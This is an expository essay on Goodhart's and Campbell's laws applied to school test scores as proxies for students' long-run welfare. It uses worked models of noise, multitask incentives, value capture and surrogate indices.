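# Goodhart's law and school test scores as proxies for students' long-run welfare

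## What test scores measure, what welfare means, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. School test scores are one of its best-known applications. Governments judge schools by their pupils' scores, and some use the results to set teachers' pay, rank schools or close them. Parents and governments ultimately want schooling to lead to, among other things, a decent income and a happy life, but these take decades to show, while a test yields a number within weeks. The score is therefore a proxy, something people measure in place of a goal that is hard or slow to measure. It also becomes a target once rewards, penalties or public rankings depend on it.

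### How a test samples a domain

A standardised test gives every pupil the same tasks, under the same conditions, with the same marking. The word "standardised" refers only to this uniformity, though many people use it for multiple-choice papers or for anything a testing company sells (Koretz, 2008). Teachers and parents want to know about the domain, the whole body of knowledge and skill in a subject, but a test covers only a small sample of it. This is the main point of *Measuring Up*, by the American testing researcher Daniel Koretz. Eighth-grade mathematics in the United States, for pupils of about thirteen, might include arithmetic, measurement, plane geometry, basic algebra and data analysis, which is too much to examine in full. The test's designers therefore decide how much weight each part deserves, draw up a blueprint, and write questions that sample the domain.

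Koretz gives the example of a magazine publisher who wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to test them all, so the publisher tests the applicants on 40. The publisher needs words that some applicants know and others do not, such as "feckless" or "minuscule". Very rare words would leave everyone with a score near zero, and everyone knows "bath" and "carpet". Suppose an applicant knows 60 per cent of the suitable words. If the publisher draws 40 of them at random, the expected score is 24, and the actual score will typically differ from that by about three words (the square root of 40 × 0.6 × 0.4 is 3.1). *Truth in testing*, a review of Koretz's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises his comparison of tests to opinion polls, which use a small sample of likely voters to represent the electorate, with a margin of error.

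Luck of this kind averages out over many pupils, but the effects of choosing which material to test do not. New Learning Online's *Koretz on What Educational Testing Tells Us* compares two versions of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the US government gives to samples of pupils across the country. Both showed mathematics improving in grades four and eight, but one showed markedly faster improvement. The tests sampled somewhat different parts of mathematics, and pupils had improved more in some parts than in others, so the trends could differ without either test being at fault.

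Testing specialists call a score reliable if it changes little from one measurement to the next. A reliable score can still mislead, like a bathroom scale that always reads too high. Koretz insists that validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, never of the test itself. A good end-of-course statistics exam supports conclusions about how well a pupil knows basic statistics, but only weak ones about the pupil's mathematics in general. By the same reasoning, a conclusion about that pupil's income at forty needs separate evidence.

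Short written questions with fixed answers suit this kind of sampling because a pupil can answer dozens of them in an hour, which gives a larger sample, and a machine can read the answer sheet. An essay or a laboratory task may fill the whole hour and needs a trained marker, and two markers may disagree. But short questions miss a good deal. Koretz lists pupils' motivation to learn, their readiness to use school learning outside the classroom, their skill at working with others, and their ability to handle some complex problems. Testers have long known this, and the National Association of Scholars' review of the book, *Measuring Up*, connects the point with a 1951 paper by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of educational testing. Some of the missing qualities plausibly matter in adult life. Koretz advises anyone judging a school to be wary of high maths scores if the pupils look very bored in maths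 lessons, because an aversion to the subject "will cost them later in life".

### Goodhart's remark about money

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, and his remark was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could influence more directly. Many chose the quantity of money, because in past data it had moved with incomes and therefore with prices.

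Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes what followed in Britain. In 1970 the Bank of England published research, much of it Goodhart's own, that found a fairly stable link between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since a stable link meant that interest rates alone would keep money under control. The banks, now free to compete, offered much better interest on deposits. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The broad measure of money, £M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits, rose far more in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributes a large part of the rise to the change of regime. The link remained stable for M1, a narrower measure that the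 Bank had not made its main gauge.

Goodhart saw a similar pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974 such links became unreliable in most developed countries, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made a joke of this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia, the host, lists as the first reference to the law. His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The memoir has a harsher version, in which the regularity "will collapse". The softer wording is more useful for schools because it leaves open how far and how quickly a regularity weakens,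 which can only be determined from data.

The Lucas critique, named for the economist Robert Lucas, is a more formal relative of Goodhart's law. When the authorities change the rules, people change their behaviour, so relationships estimated under the old rules stop holding. Goodhart adds that the authorities have incentives too. They want to show that they have met their targets, and they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. An education ministry that has promised higher scores has the same incentive.

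### Campbell's law and the later slogan

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes, and he also wrote about schools. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, quotes Campbell's law from his article of December 1976. The more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator comes under "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the social processes they want to monitor.

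Audrey Amrein-Beardsley's *New York Times Article on “Grading Teachers by the Test”*, published by the National Education Policy Center, quotes Campbell's view that achievement tests may well be "valuable indicators of general school achievement" as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. When scores become the goal of teaching, he argued, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. He had in mind a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions from the final test. Opponents of testing often cite Campbell's law as a reason to give up test-based accountability, which rewards, penalises or publicly rates schools by their results. The Fordham Institute replies that Campbell thought measurement was essential and believed that people could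 reduce the distortion.

The best-known version came two decades later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The line appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability, and applied it to the upper second-class degree. The more people expect that result, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

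The slogan leaves out Goodhart's most important word, "regularity", which means a relation between two things rather than a single measure. In his case, the relation was between money on one side and incomes and prices on the other. Davies gives two counterexamples to the slogan in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A government that wants to eliminate smallpox can count infections and try to bring the count to zero. In both cases the target is the goal itself, so there is no proxy whose relation to the goal could break. Davies grants that people can game any target, but treats that as a wider problem than Goodhart's, and would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want".

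He advises targeting the thing one cares about, but schools can do this only partly. A minister who wanted to reward primary schools for their pupils' incomes at age forty would have to wait about thirty years. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous, which is a good reason to stay close to the 1975 wording.

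The vocabulary test illustrates the original idea. Koretz imagines that someone who has seen the test stops each applicant on the way in and teaches them all 40 words. Most applicants then score high, and those who paid attention outscore others with larger vocabularies. The words are as well chosen as before, and the applicants do know them, but knowing these 40 no longer indicates knowing thousands of others. Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than the learning they are supposed to measure.

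In schools, the link between learning and later life could also weaken, even if every point on the test reflected real learning. A school might improve its pupils' mathematics by cutting music and group projects, and those activities might have done more for the pupils in the long run.

### What welfare could mean

Long-run welfare is how well a student's life goes after school. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues sort their answers into two families in *Educational goods and values*. On objective theories, things such as health, complex and socially valuable work, and intimate relationships make a life go well regardless of how the person feels about them. On subjective theories, how well a life goes depends on how happy the person feels or, in a version common among economists, on how far the person's preferences are satisfied.

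Rather than choose between these theories, Brighouse and colleagues look for things that would help on nearly any of them. They use the term "educational goods" for the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that children develop for their own benefit and for that of others. The summary of their later book, Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues (2020), in *Educational Goods*, names six capacities that schools should build:

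- economic productivity
- personal autonomy
- democratic competence
- healthy personal relationships
- regarding others as moral equals
- personal fulfilment

Autonomy, for instance, includes knowing enough about oneself and other occupations to judge whether to follow the career one's parents have in mind. Some items on the list mainly benefit other people. For example, a voter who weighs evidence fairly may gain little from it personally.

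Brighouse and colleagues ask schools to provide opportunities to flourish rather than flourishing itself, because people sometimes choose badly, fall ill or have accidents. So even a perfect measure of what a school had given its pupils would predict their later lives imperfectly. They also count "childhood goods", the parts of a child's daily experience that matter whether or not they lead to anything. On that view, a miserable year of drilling does some harm even if it helps the child later.

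Autonomy and moral respect are hard to track over thirty years because no public agency records them and researchers have no agreed scale for them. Income is far easier to track because tax authorities record it for most workers every year, and in some countries researchers can link those records to old school files. Life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, takes a single survey question, which interviewers can repeat in the same words for decades. Each of these two measures is close to what one of the subjective theories counts as welfare. Income gives people some power to satisfy their preferences, and a life-satisfaction rating records how they judge their own lives, though someone can feel cheerful most days and still rate their life low.

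Measures of former pupils' income and contentment are also proxies for welfare, and neither captures much of what a person does for others. One advantage they have over test scores as evidence is that teachers have little reason to distort them, because governments rarely reward schools for either.

### Standard deviation, value-added and high stakes

Ten points on one test may mean more than ten on another, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a pupil who scores 600 is one SD above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that pupil has scored higher than about 84 per cent of the others. A programme that raises scores by 0.1 SD adds ten points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original group to above about 54 per cent of it.

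A school's average score is a poor measure of its teaching, because pupils arrive with different advantages. The Hoover Institution's *Examinations for Educational Productivity* gives this as its reason for preferring gains to scores at a single point in time. Value-added is the estimated effect of a teacher or school after allowing for where the students started. Suppose one school's pupils go from 400 to 480 on a test, while pupils elsewhere who also start at 400 reach 460. The school's value-added is 20 points, or 0.2 SD. A second school's pupils go from 520 to 560 on the same test, but similar pupils elsewhere reach 570, so its value-added is minus 10 even though its scores are higher than the first school's. The estimate depends on how well it allows for starting points. If the first school's pupils also had more help at home, that help accounts for some of the 20 points.

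A test is high-stakes if its results have consequences for students, teachers or schools. The same reading test can be low-stakes when a government gives it to a sample of students and publishes only the national average, and high-stakes when the government uses the results to decide which schools to close.

### Three questions

Test scores predict welfare if pupils with higher scores go on to earn more and rate their lives more highly. Scores could predict welfare even if they had no effect on it, for instance because well-off parents help their children both in exams and in finding jobs.

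Raising a pupil's test score may or may not raise their welfare. If a teacher or programme raises the score by 0.1 SD, the pupil's later income may rise by as much as a comparison between higher- and lower-scoring pupils would suggest, by less, or not at all.

The third question is whether the link between scores and welfare still holds when scores become a target. Teachers who raised scores when nothing depended on them may have done it by teaching the whole subject well, but teachers whose pay depends on scores have other ways to raise them. In 1970 the Bank of England had good evidence that money moved with incomes, and it took that as evidence about what would happen under new rules. For schools, answering the third question requires evidence from places where rewards already depend on scores.

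## Theory: how a target distorts a measure

Rewarding a score can weaken its link with later welfare in several ways, some much more harmful than others. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional and extremal variants can arise when someone only selects by the score, as a university does when it admits the highest-scoring applicants. The causal variant arises when someone intervenes to change the score or something connected with it, and the adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. The four variants often occur together.

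### Noise and the highest scores

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, such as the luck of which questions come up. Anyone who picks the highest scorers therefore picks pupils with more knowledge than average and also more luck than average. In the simplest model, the score M equals the goal G plus noise, where G might be the pupil's real command of the subject. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among pupils who score m, the average value of G is then

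E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

where var, the variance, is the square of the SD. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of G from M, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is simply var(G), and the variance of M is the sum of the two variances.

If G has an SD of 1 and the noise an SD of 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25, so G accounts for 0.8 of the variance in scores. Pupils who score 2 have an average G of 1.6, and luck accounts for the other 0.4. Pupils who score 3 have an average G of 2.4, so the highest scorers are still the best pupils on average, but by less than their scores suggest. The same effect can make a useless programme look effective. If a ministry gives extra help to pupils who scored minus 2, their average on the next test will be about minus 1.6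 even if the help does nothing.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no measure avoids this effect, since every inexact measure has some noise. However, a loss of one fifth is far from a collapse.

The fraction changes if the noise is correlated with the goal, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) include in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the noise and c their covariance, the fraction is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). Suppose the "noise" is mostly test drill and the schools that teach worst drill most, so c is negative. With the invented values a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less learning. This can happen only if drill varies more between schools than learning does. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the goal varies more than the noise, so in their model the average goal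 keeps rising with the score.

### Rare but very large errors

The harm from noise also depends on its tails, meaning how often very large values occur. A bell curve has thin tails, so a value five SDs from the middle turns up less than once in a million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, very large values are rare but common enough to matter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the selection of an ever smaller group of top scorers. When both the goal and the noise in the score follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the group's average goal keeps rising. The outcome is much worse when the noise follows a power law and the goal has a limited range. Stricter selection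 then raises the average goal at first, but later lowers it until the group is no better than the whole population. Along the way, the correlation within the group turns negative. This happens because the strictest selection picks scores far above anything that learning could produce, and those scores must come mostly from large errors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that real learning over a year varies across 1,000 classes with an SD of 0.1, and that luck adds noise with the same SD. The five classes with the largest measured gains would typically have learned about 0.2 more than average. Now suppose that someone alters the answer sheets in five otherwise typical classes, adding 1.0 to each class's measured gain. Those classes will almost certainly take the top five places, although their real learning is about average, and a ministry that gave prizes to the top five would be rewarding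 only cheating. Yet the correlation between measured and real gains across all 1,000 classes falls only from 0.71 to 0.63, so a researcher who checked the measure as a whole might notice little wrong.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for unfavourable cases. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too strict for ordinary luck on a test, which has thin tails. It also does not apply if the goal has a heavier tail than the noise, because the highest scores are then an excellent guide to the goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a similar contrast between thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in training AI systems on human ratings.

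### Leaving the observed range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure moves a measure beyond the range in which people observed its relation to the goal. The relation may have been a simplification that worked only in that range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h hours of mathematics a week add 10h − h²/2 units to a pupil's later welfare, and that every school teaches between two and four hours. Two hours add 18 units and four add 32. A straight line between these points predicts 25 units for three hours, where the true figure is 25.5, so a researcher will have little reason to doubt the line. For 14 hours the line predicts 102 units, but the true figure is 42, which is less than the 50 units from ten hours, even though mathematics scores might well rise throughout.

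In other cases the relation between a measure and what it stands for changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A test has a similar limit, because a pupil who already answers every question correctly cannot score higher by learning more. In a school where most pupils score near the maximum, avoiding careless mistakes may be almost the only way to raise the average.

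### Changing the score, and people who respond

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the pattern of causes that made the score and the goal move together. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) notes that students who sit near the front usually get better grades, but this relationship will probably disappear if a teacher moves the weakest students there. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, students who are good at taking tests tend to do well on two different tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that skill changes and the two scores are likely to correlate less, though the students may be no worse off.

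The same difficulty arises with later income, because well-off parents help their children with both exams and jobs. Exam coaching can improve a pupil's results without providing that parental help, so the higher score may not lead to a higher income. Researchers therefore need strict conditions to use a short-run score as a surrogate for a later outcome.

Adversarial Goodhart involves people who know how others will use the score. A private school that expects parents to choose by average score can admit only children who already test well, and parents looking for good teaching will then in effect be choosing it for its intake. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this behaviour to Campbell's law. They call it the "cobra effect" when the reward itself prompts the behaviour, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The University of Bonn's *What do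 peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview with the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza, describes a better-documented case. The French authorities in Hanoi paid for rat tails, and soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably left to breed. A teacher paid by the class average has a comparable incentive to keep weak pupils at home on the day of the test. Goodhart's own example also belongs here, since the British banks were pursuing profit when they disrupted the link between money and incomes.

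People can distort a measure without meaning to. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) describes a computer model in which competitors with low measured results drop out and copies of the winners replace them, so whatever practices raise the measure spread. By the same logic, a city that closed its lowest-scoring schools and told new ones to imitate the survivors would spread score-raising practices even if every teacher were honest.

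### Paying for one task among several

Most of the ways a teacher might respond to a bonus are less dramatic than cheating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Standard economic models of incentive pay could not settle the dispute because the worker in them had only one task.

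In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into tested skills and how much into untested ones. The employer sees only a score, which depends on the tested effort plus random error, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each point. The teacher weighs the expected pay against the burden of the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary still does some work, including work that no one measures.

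The effect of a bonus depends heavily on whether effort on one task makes the other more burdensome. If only total hours matter to the teacher, even a tiny bonus for tested work draws all the effort into it, because an hour of untested work is just as burdensome and earns no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus. Their proof concerns a builder whose customer can measure speed but not care, and they apply the same reasoning to teachers.

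An invented example shows how a moderate bonus can help while a large one does harm. A teacher has ten hours a week to divide between tested and untested skills. Spending h hours on either skill adds 20h − h² units to the pupils' welfare, so each extra hour adds less than the one before, and an even split is best. Each hour spent on the tested skill also raises the class's average score by one point. With no bonus, the teacher prefers to spend three hours on the tested skill and seven on the untested one. For every £10 of bonus offered per point, the teacher moves one more hour to the tested skill.

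| Bonus per point | Tested hours | Untested hours | Pupils' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 3 | 7 | 142 |
| £20 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| £40 | 7 | 3 | 142 |
| £50 | 8 | 2 | 132 |
| £70 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The score rises with every step in the bonus, but welfare peaks at £20. At £40 the pupils are as well off as with no bonus, and above that they are worse off. The effect on welfare depends on how the teacher initially divided the hours. If the teacher had begun with an even split, any bonus would have lowered welfare. If the teacher did not mind how the ten hours were divided, the head could get an even split just by asking, while a bonus of £1 would cut the pupils' welfare from 150 to 100.

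Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weaker ones. This works only if schools can teach basic skills and higher-level thinking separately, which is doubtful in a subject like history, where pupils need facts to reason about.

A measure can also misdirect effort even if it contains no random error. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare their model with one by the economist George Baker, in which workers know more than their employer about what each situation calls for. If the measure gives some kinds of work too much weight, workers put their effort into the work that raises their pay most, and the employer does best to offer weaker incentives.

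Suppose an hour spent explaining ideas adds one point to the score and four units to the pupils' welfare. An hour of drill on old test papers also adds one point, but takes away one unit by boring them. If each activity becomes more tiring the longer it goes on, a teacher who wants the bonus will do equal amounts of both, and each pair of hours will add three units of welfare. If an hour of drill took away five units instead, each pair would subtract one, and any bonus would harm the pupils. Yet if no one drilled before the bonus, score and welfare would be perfectly correlated in past data.

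Braganza represents this alignment as the angle between two arrows, one pointing towards higher scores and the other towards the goal. Work aimed entirely at the score still helps the goal somewhat when the angle is below 90 degrees, but harms it when the angle is above 90 degrees. The angle is about 59 degrees when drill takes away one unit and about 96 degrees when it takes away five.

### Coming to care about the score

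The teacher in these examples knows that the score is not the goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people lose sight of the difference. According to Nguyen, value capture happens when a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, which then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, unaltered. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a shorter definition from an interview, in which "the simplified version takes over".

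Nguyen's main example is the US News and World Report ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Law schools used to pursue different missions, such as research, corporate practice or service to a poor community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the ranking appeared, most applicants whose online discussions the sociologists read seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school they could. The schools changed too, because those that fell in the ranking lost donations and applicants. Nguyen treats the schools' behaviour as a response to bad incentives, since administrators could follow the ranking without believing in it. The applicants, however, had adopted the ranking as their own idea of a good school.

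Gaming and value capture should therefore look different once the reward is removed. A teacher who drills pupils only for a bonus has no reason to continue without it, whereas one who has come to see high scores as the point of teaching will carry on. Value capture may not need a reward at all. Nguyen cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers warned that it was a gross oversimplification and attached no rewards to it, but governments still became intent on raising their rank. A public league table of schools could have the same effect on head teachers, even if their pay does not depend on it.

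Using a score as a guide is not value capture as long as people keep checking it against what they really want. A pupil who aims for a certain mark to study engineering, and sometimes asks whether engineering still appeals, is still choosing their own goals. Nguyen also describes a partly hidden form, "application capture". For example, a teacher might sincerely say that curiosity matters most but judge every lesson by quiz results.

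Numbers appeal to people because they are quick to grasp, easy to compare and useful for justifying a decision to strangers. An admissions officer can sort thousands of applicants by grade average in a spreadsheet but can't sort written comments that way, even though comments could address what each student hopes to do. Nguyen thinks people's own lives suffer as a result. People find out which aims suit them by trying them and noticing whether they feel absorbed or miserable. Nguyen was miserable trying to move up the difficulty scale for rock climbs, and much happier after deciding to look for elegant ones. A student who makes the grade average a purpose in life may never make such adjustments, and so could learn everything on the test and still be less satisfied later.

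This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in schools. Espeland and Sauder studied adults choosing a professional school, and many employers also look at the ranking, so it is hard to separate caring about rank from wanting a good job. Nguyen accepts that some applicants were only responding to incentives, and that the benefits of value capture can outweigh its harms when a simple number motivates people to do something they want to do.

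### When a target can help

None of these models implies that every target must fail. Some loss from noise is unavoidable, but with thin-tailed errors a higher score still means the goal is better met on average. Braganza assumes, but does not show, that the angle is below 90 degrees in most cases. In his model, the distortion settles at a level that depends partly on how much people want to do their job well for its own sake.

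Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a more exact answer for skills that support each other. If the score has no random error, the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more tested teaching, B₂ is the value of a little more untested teaching, and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the number of untested hours the teacher gives up for each extra tested hour. Suppose B₁ is 6 and B₂ is 9. If the teacher gives up half an hour of untested work for each extra tested hour, the best bonus is 6 − (9 × 0.5) = 1.5. If the teacher gives up 0.8 of an hour, the formula yields 6 − (9 × 0.8) = −1.2, and the school should offer no bonus. But preparing a lesson on the tested material may also make the untested material easier to teach. If each extra tested hour leads to an extra half-hour of untested work, the best bonus rises to 6 + (9 × 0.5) = 10.5.

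Lessons in a tested skill may also directly improve untested skills, as when reading lessons help pupils follow an argument. Suppose that, in the ten-hour example, each hour on the tested skill does as much for the untested skill as half an hour of lessons in it. The best division is then eight hours on the tested skill and two on the untested one, which gives the pupils 180 units of welfare. If the teacher spends all ten hours on the tested skill, they still get 175, compared with about 149 when the teacher gets no bonus and spends three hours on it. A bonus of any size leaves these pupils at least as well off as they would be without one, provided each hour on the tested skill does as much for the untested skill as at least 16 minutes of lessons in it.

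That conclusion assumes that teachers don't change what they teach in the tested hours once a bonus is at stake. A teacher might replace the discussion of a novel with practice questions that raise the score just as much but do nothing for the untested skill. In that case the figures in the table apply again, and any bonus above £40 makes the pupils worse off.

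## Theory: when a short-run score can stand in for a later outcome

A cancer trial may need many years to show whether a treatment lengthens patients' lives, so medical researchers often measure tumour size instead. Tumour size here is a surrogate, a short-run outcome used to estimate an effect on a long-run one. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Among patients whose tumours are the same size after the trial, the treated and untreated should survive equally long. If their survival differs, the treatment affects survival in a way that tumour size does not capture.

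Economists who study schools have the same difficulty, and *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) adapts the medical method to it. Researchers use two groups of people. In the first, a trial, they know who took part in a programme and how everyone scored soon afterwards, but not what anyone later earned. In the second, which is often older, they know scores and earnings but not who took part in any programme. From the second group they calculate the average earnings of people with each combination of scores, a prediction called the surrogate index. They then estimate the programme's effect on earnings by subtracting the average index of the trial's control group from that of its participants.

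### Three conditions

Let W be 1 for a pupil in the programme and 0 for any other pupil, S the pupil's short-run scores, Y the later outcome, X what researchers know about the pupil beforehand, and P the group the pupil belongs to. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among pupils with the same". The estimate is correct if three conditions hold:

- Unconfoundedness, W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, within the trial. S(1) and Y(1) are the score and outcome a pupil would have with the programme, and S(0) and Y(0) those without it. Among similar pupils, chance alone decides who takes part, so researchers can measure the programme's effect on the score.
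- Surrogacy, W ⊥ Y | S, X, also within the trial. This is Prentice's criterion. Participants and other pupils with the same scores and background do equally well later.
- Comparability, P ⊥ Y | S, X. Pupils with the same scores and background do equally well later whichever group they belong to.

A randomised trial guarantees unconfoundedness, but nothing guarantees the other two assumptions. Athey and colleagues show that those two cannot be tested with data from these two groups alone, because no one's record shows both whether they were in the programme and their later outcome.

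With one score and straight-line relations, the arithmetic is short. Let A be the programme's effect on the score, B the extra income that goes with each extra point, and D the income gap between participants and other pupils with the same score. Then

true effect = A × B + D

The surrogate estimate is A × B. Surrogacy requires D to be zero.

### A choice between two programmes

Jesse Rothstein, in *Forecasting Long-Term Effects of Investments in Children and Youth*, applies the method to a choice between two programmes. Programme 1 raises test scores but not non-cognitive skills, such as self-control and persistence. Programme 2 does the reverse. Rothstein's outcome is adult poverty, but income works the same way. His formula for the predicted effect is

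τ = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the programme's effects on test scores and non-cognitive skills, and B₁ and B₂ are the differences in later income that go with them.

Suppose that 1 SD of test scores is associated with £3,000 more income a year, and 1 SD of non-cognitive skills with £2,000 more. Programme 1 raises test scores by 0.2 SD, and Programme 2 raises non-cognitive skills by 0.2 SD. The predicted gains are 0.2 × £3,000 = £600 a year for Programme 1 and 0.2 × £2,000 = £400 a year for Programme 2, so a ministry would choose Programme 1. Any one of four mistakes could make that the wrong choice.

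The pilot study's estimate of the short-run effect may be wrong. If keen parents signed their children up for Programme 1, and half of the measured gain was due to those parents, the true gain is 0.1 SD and the programme is worth only £300.

A programme may also affect later income through something no one measured. If Programme 2 also improves pupils' health, and this adds £300 to their later income, the programme is worth £700 and D is £300.

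Family income causes a less obvious error, because part of the £3,000 comes from the help well-off parents give with both exams and jobs. Suppose the scores themselves add only £1,000 per SD, and non-cognitive skills £1,500. Programme 1 is then worth £200 and Programme 2 £300. Rothstein warns that relying on such comparisons will probably favour programmes that imitate wealthy families. He would rather estimate B₁ from trials of academic tutoring and B₂ from trials of behavioural programmes.

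This error is possible even if a programme works entirely through the score. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with two equations, S = W + U and Y = S + U, where U could be help from the family, which raises both the score and later income. Without the programme, S equals U and Y equals 2S, so a researcher sees two units of income for each point. The researcher then predicts that the programme, which adds one point, will add two units of income, but it adds only one. If a participant and a non-participant have the same score, the participant has had one unit less help at home and will earn one unit less, so D is −1.

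Finally, the two groups may differ. If the £3,000 comes from data on people who left school 30 years ago, and employers now pay half as much for the same skills, Programme 1 is worth £300. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a related problem, in which people in the older data went on to receive further help that raised their incomes. The index then counts the effect of that help as part of the effect of early scores, so its predictions are too high. If high scorers at eleven used to win places at selective schools, part of their later income came from those schools, and a programme that raises every child's score does not create more places there.

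Luck on the test has the opposite effect. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, B is a fifth too low, and the index understates the benefit of a programme that improves the skill itself. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) finds that this bias shrinks towards zero as researchers add more measures of the same skill.

### The surrogate paradox

A programme can raise a score that really does lead to higher income and still leave its pupils poorer. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In the simplest case, the programme also lowers income by another route. Suppose Programme 1 takes up the afternoons when pupils used to play in teams, and they miss out on social skills that would have raised their income by £800 a year. The higher scores add £600 a year and D is −£800, so the pupils end up £200 a year worse off.

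The paradox can also arise without any side effect. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, point out that a programme may raise an intermediate outcome on average, and that outcome may raise the final one on average, while the programme's effect through the intermediate outcome is negative. This can happen if people respond differently. Suppose each extra point on a test adds £50 a year to later income for half of all pupils but takes away £10 for the other half, perhaps by drawing them away from a trade that would have suited them. The average gain is £20 a point. If a programme raises the second half's scores by ten points and leaves the first half's unchanged, scores rise by five points on average, so the index predicts an average gain of £100 a year. But pupils in the second half each lose £100 a year and the rest gain nothing, an average loss of £50.

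The economist David McKenzie gives a more realistic case in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, drawn from his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer receives the subsidy. In ordinary records, women who work at 23 are usually still working at 30, so early employment looks like a good surrogate. But those records mostly describe the women who always work, while the subsidy changes the behaviour of women who may stop when it ends. McKenzie concludes that a surrogate is valid only if it doesn't matter how a person reached a given value of it. He thinks a single test score is unlikely to meet that condition.

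### What stakes do to the conditions

How a pupil reached a score is also central to Goodhart's law. If the "programme" is the stakes themselves, W is 1 for pupils whose teachers' pay depends on the results, and surrogacy requires that pupils with the same score and background do equally well in later life with or without stakes. If teachers respond to the stakes by drilling likely questions, a pupil who scores 500 under stakes knows less than one who scores 500 without them, and D is negative. If teachers instead cut music or sport, D can be negative even though the pupil knows just as much mathematics.

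Stated this way, Goodhart's law could be refuted by evidence. Researchers would need scores and adult records for similar pupils before and after a change in the rules. If pupils with equal scores in the two periods went on to have equal incomes and life satisfaction, the law would have failed in that case. A negative D would support the law, but would not by itself distinguish the effects of drill from those of neglecting other subjects.

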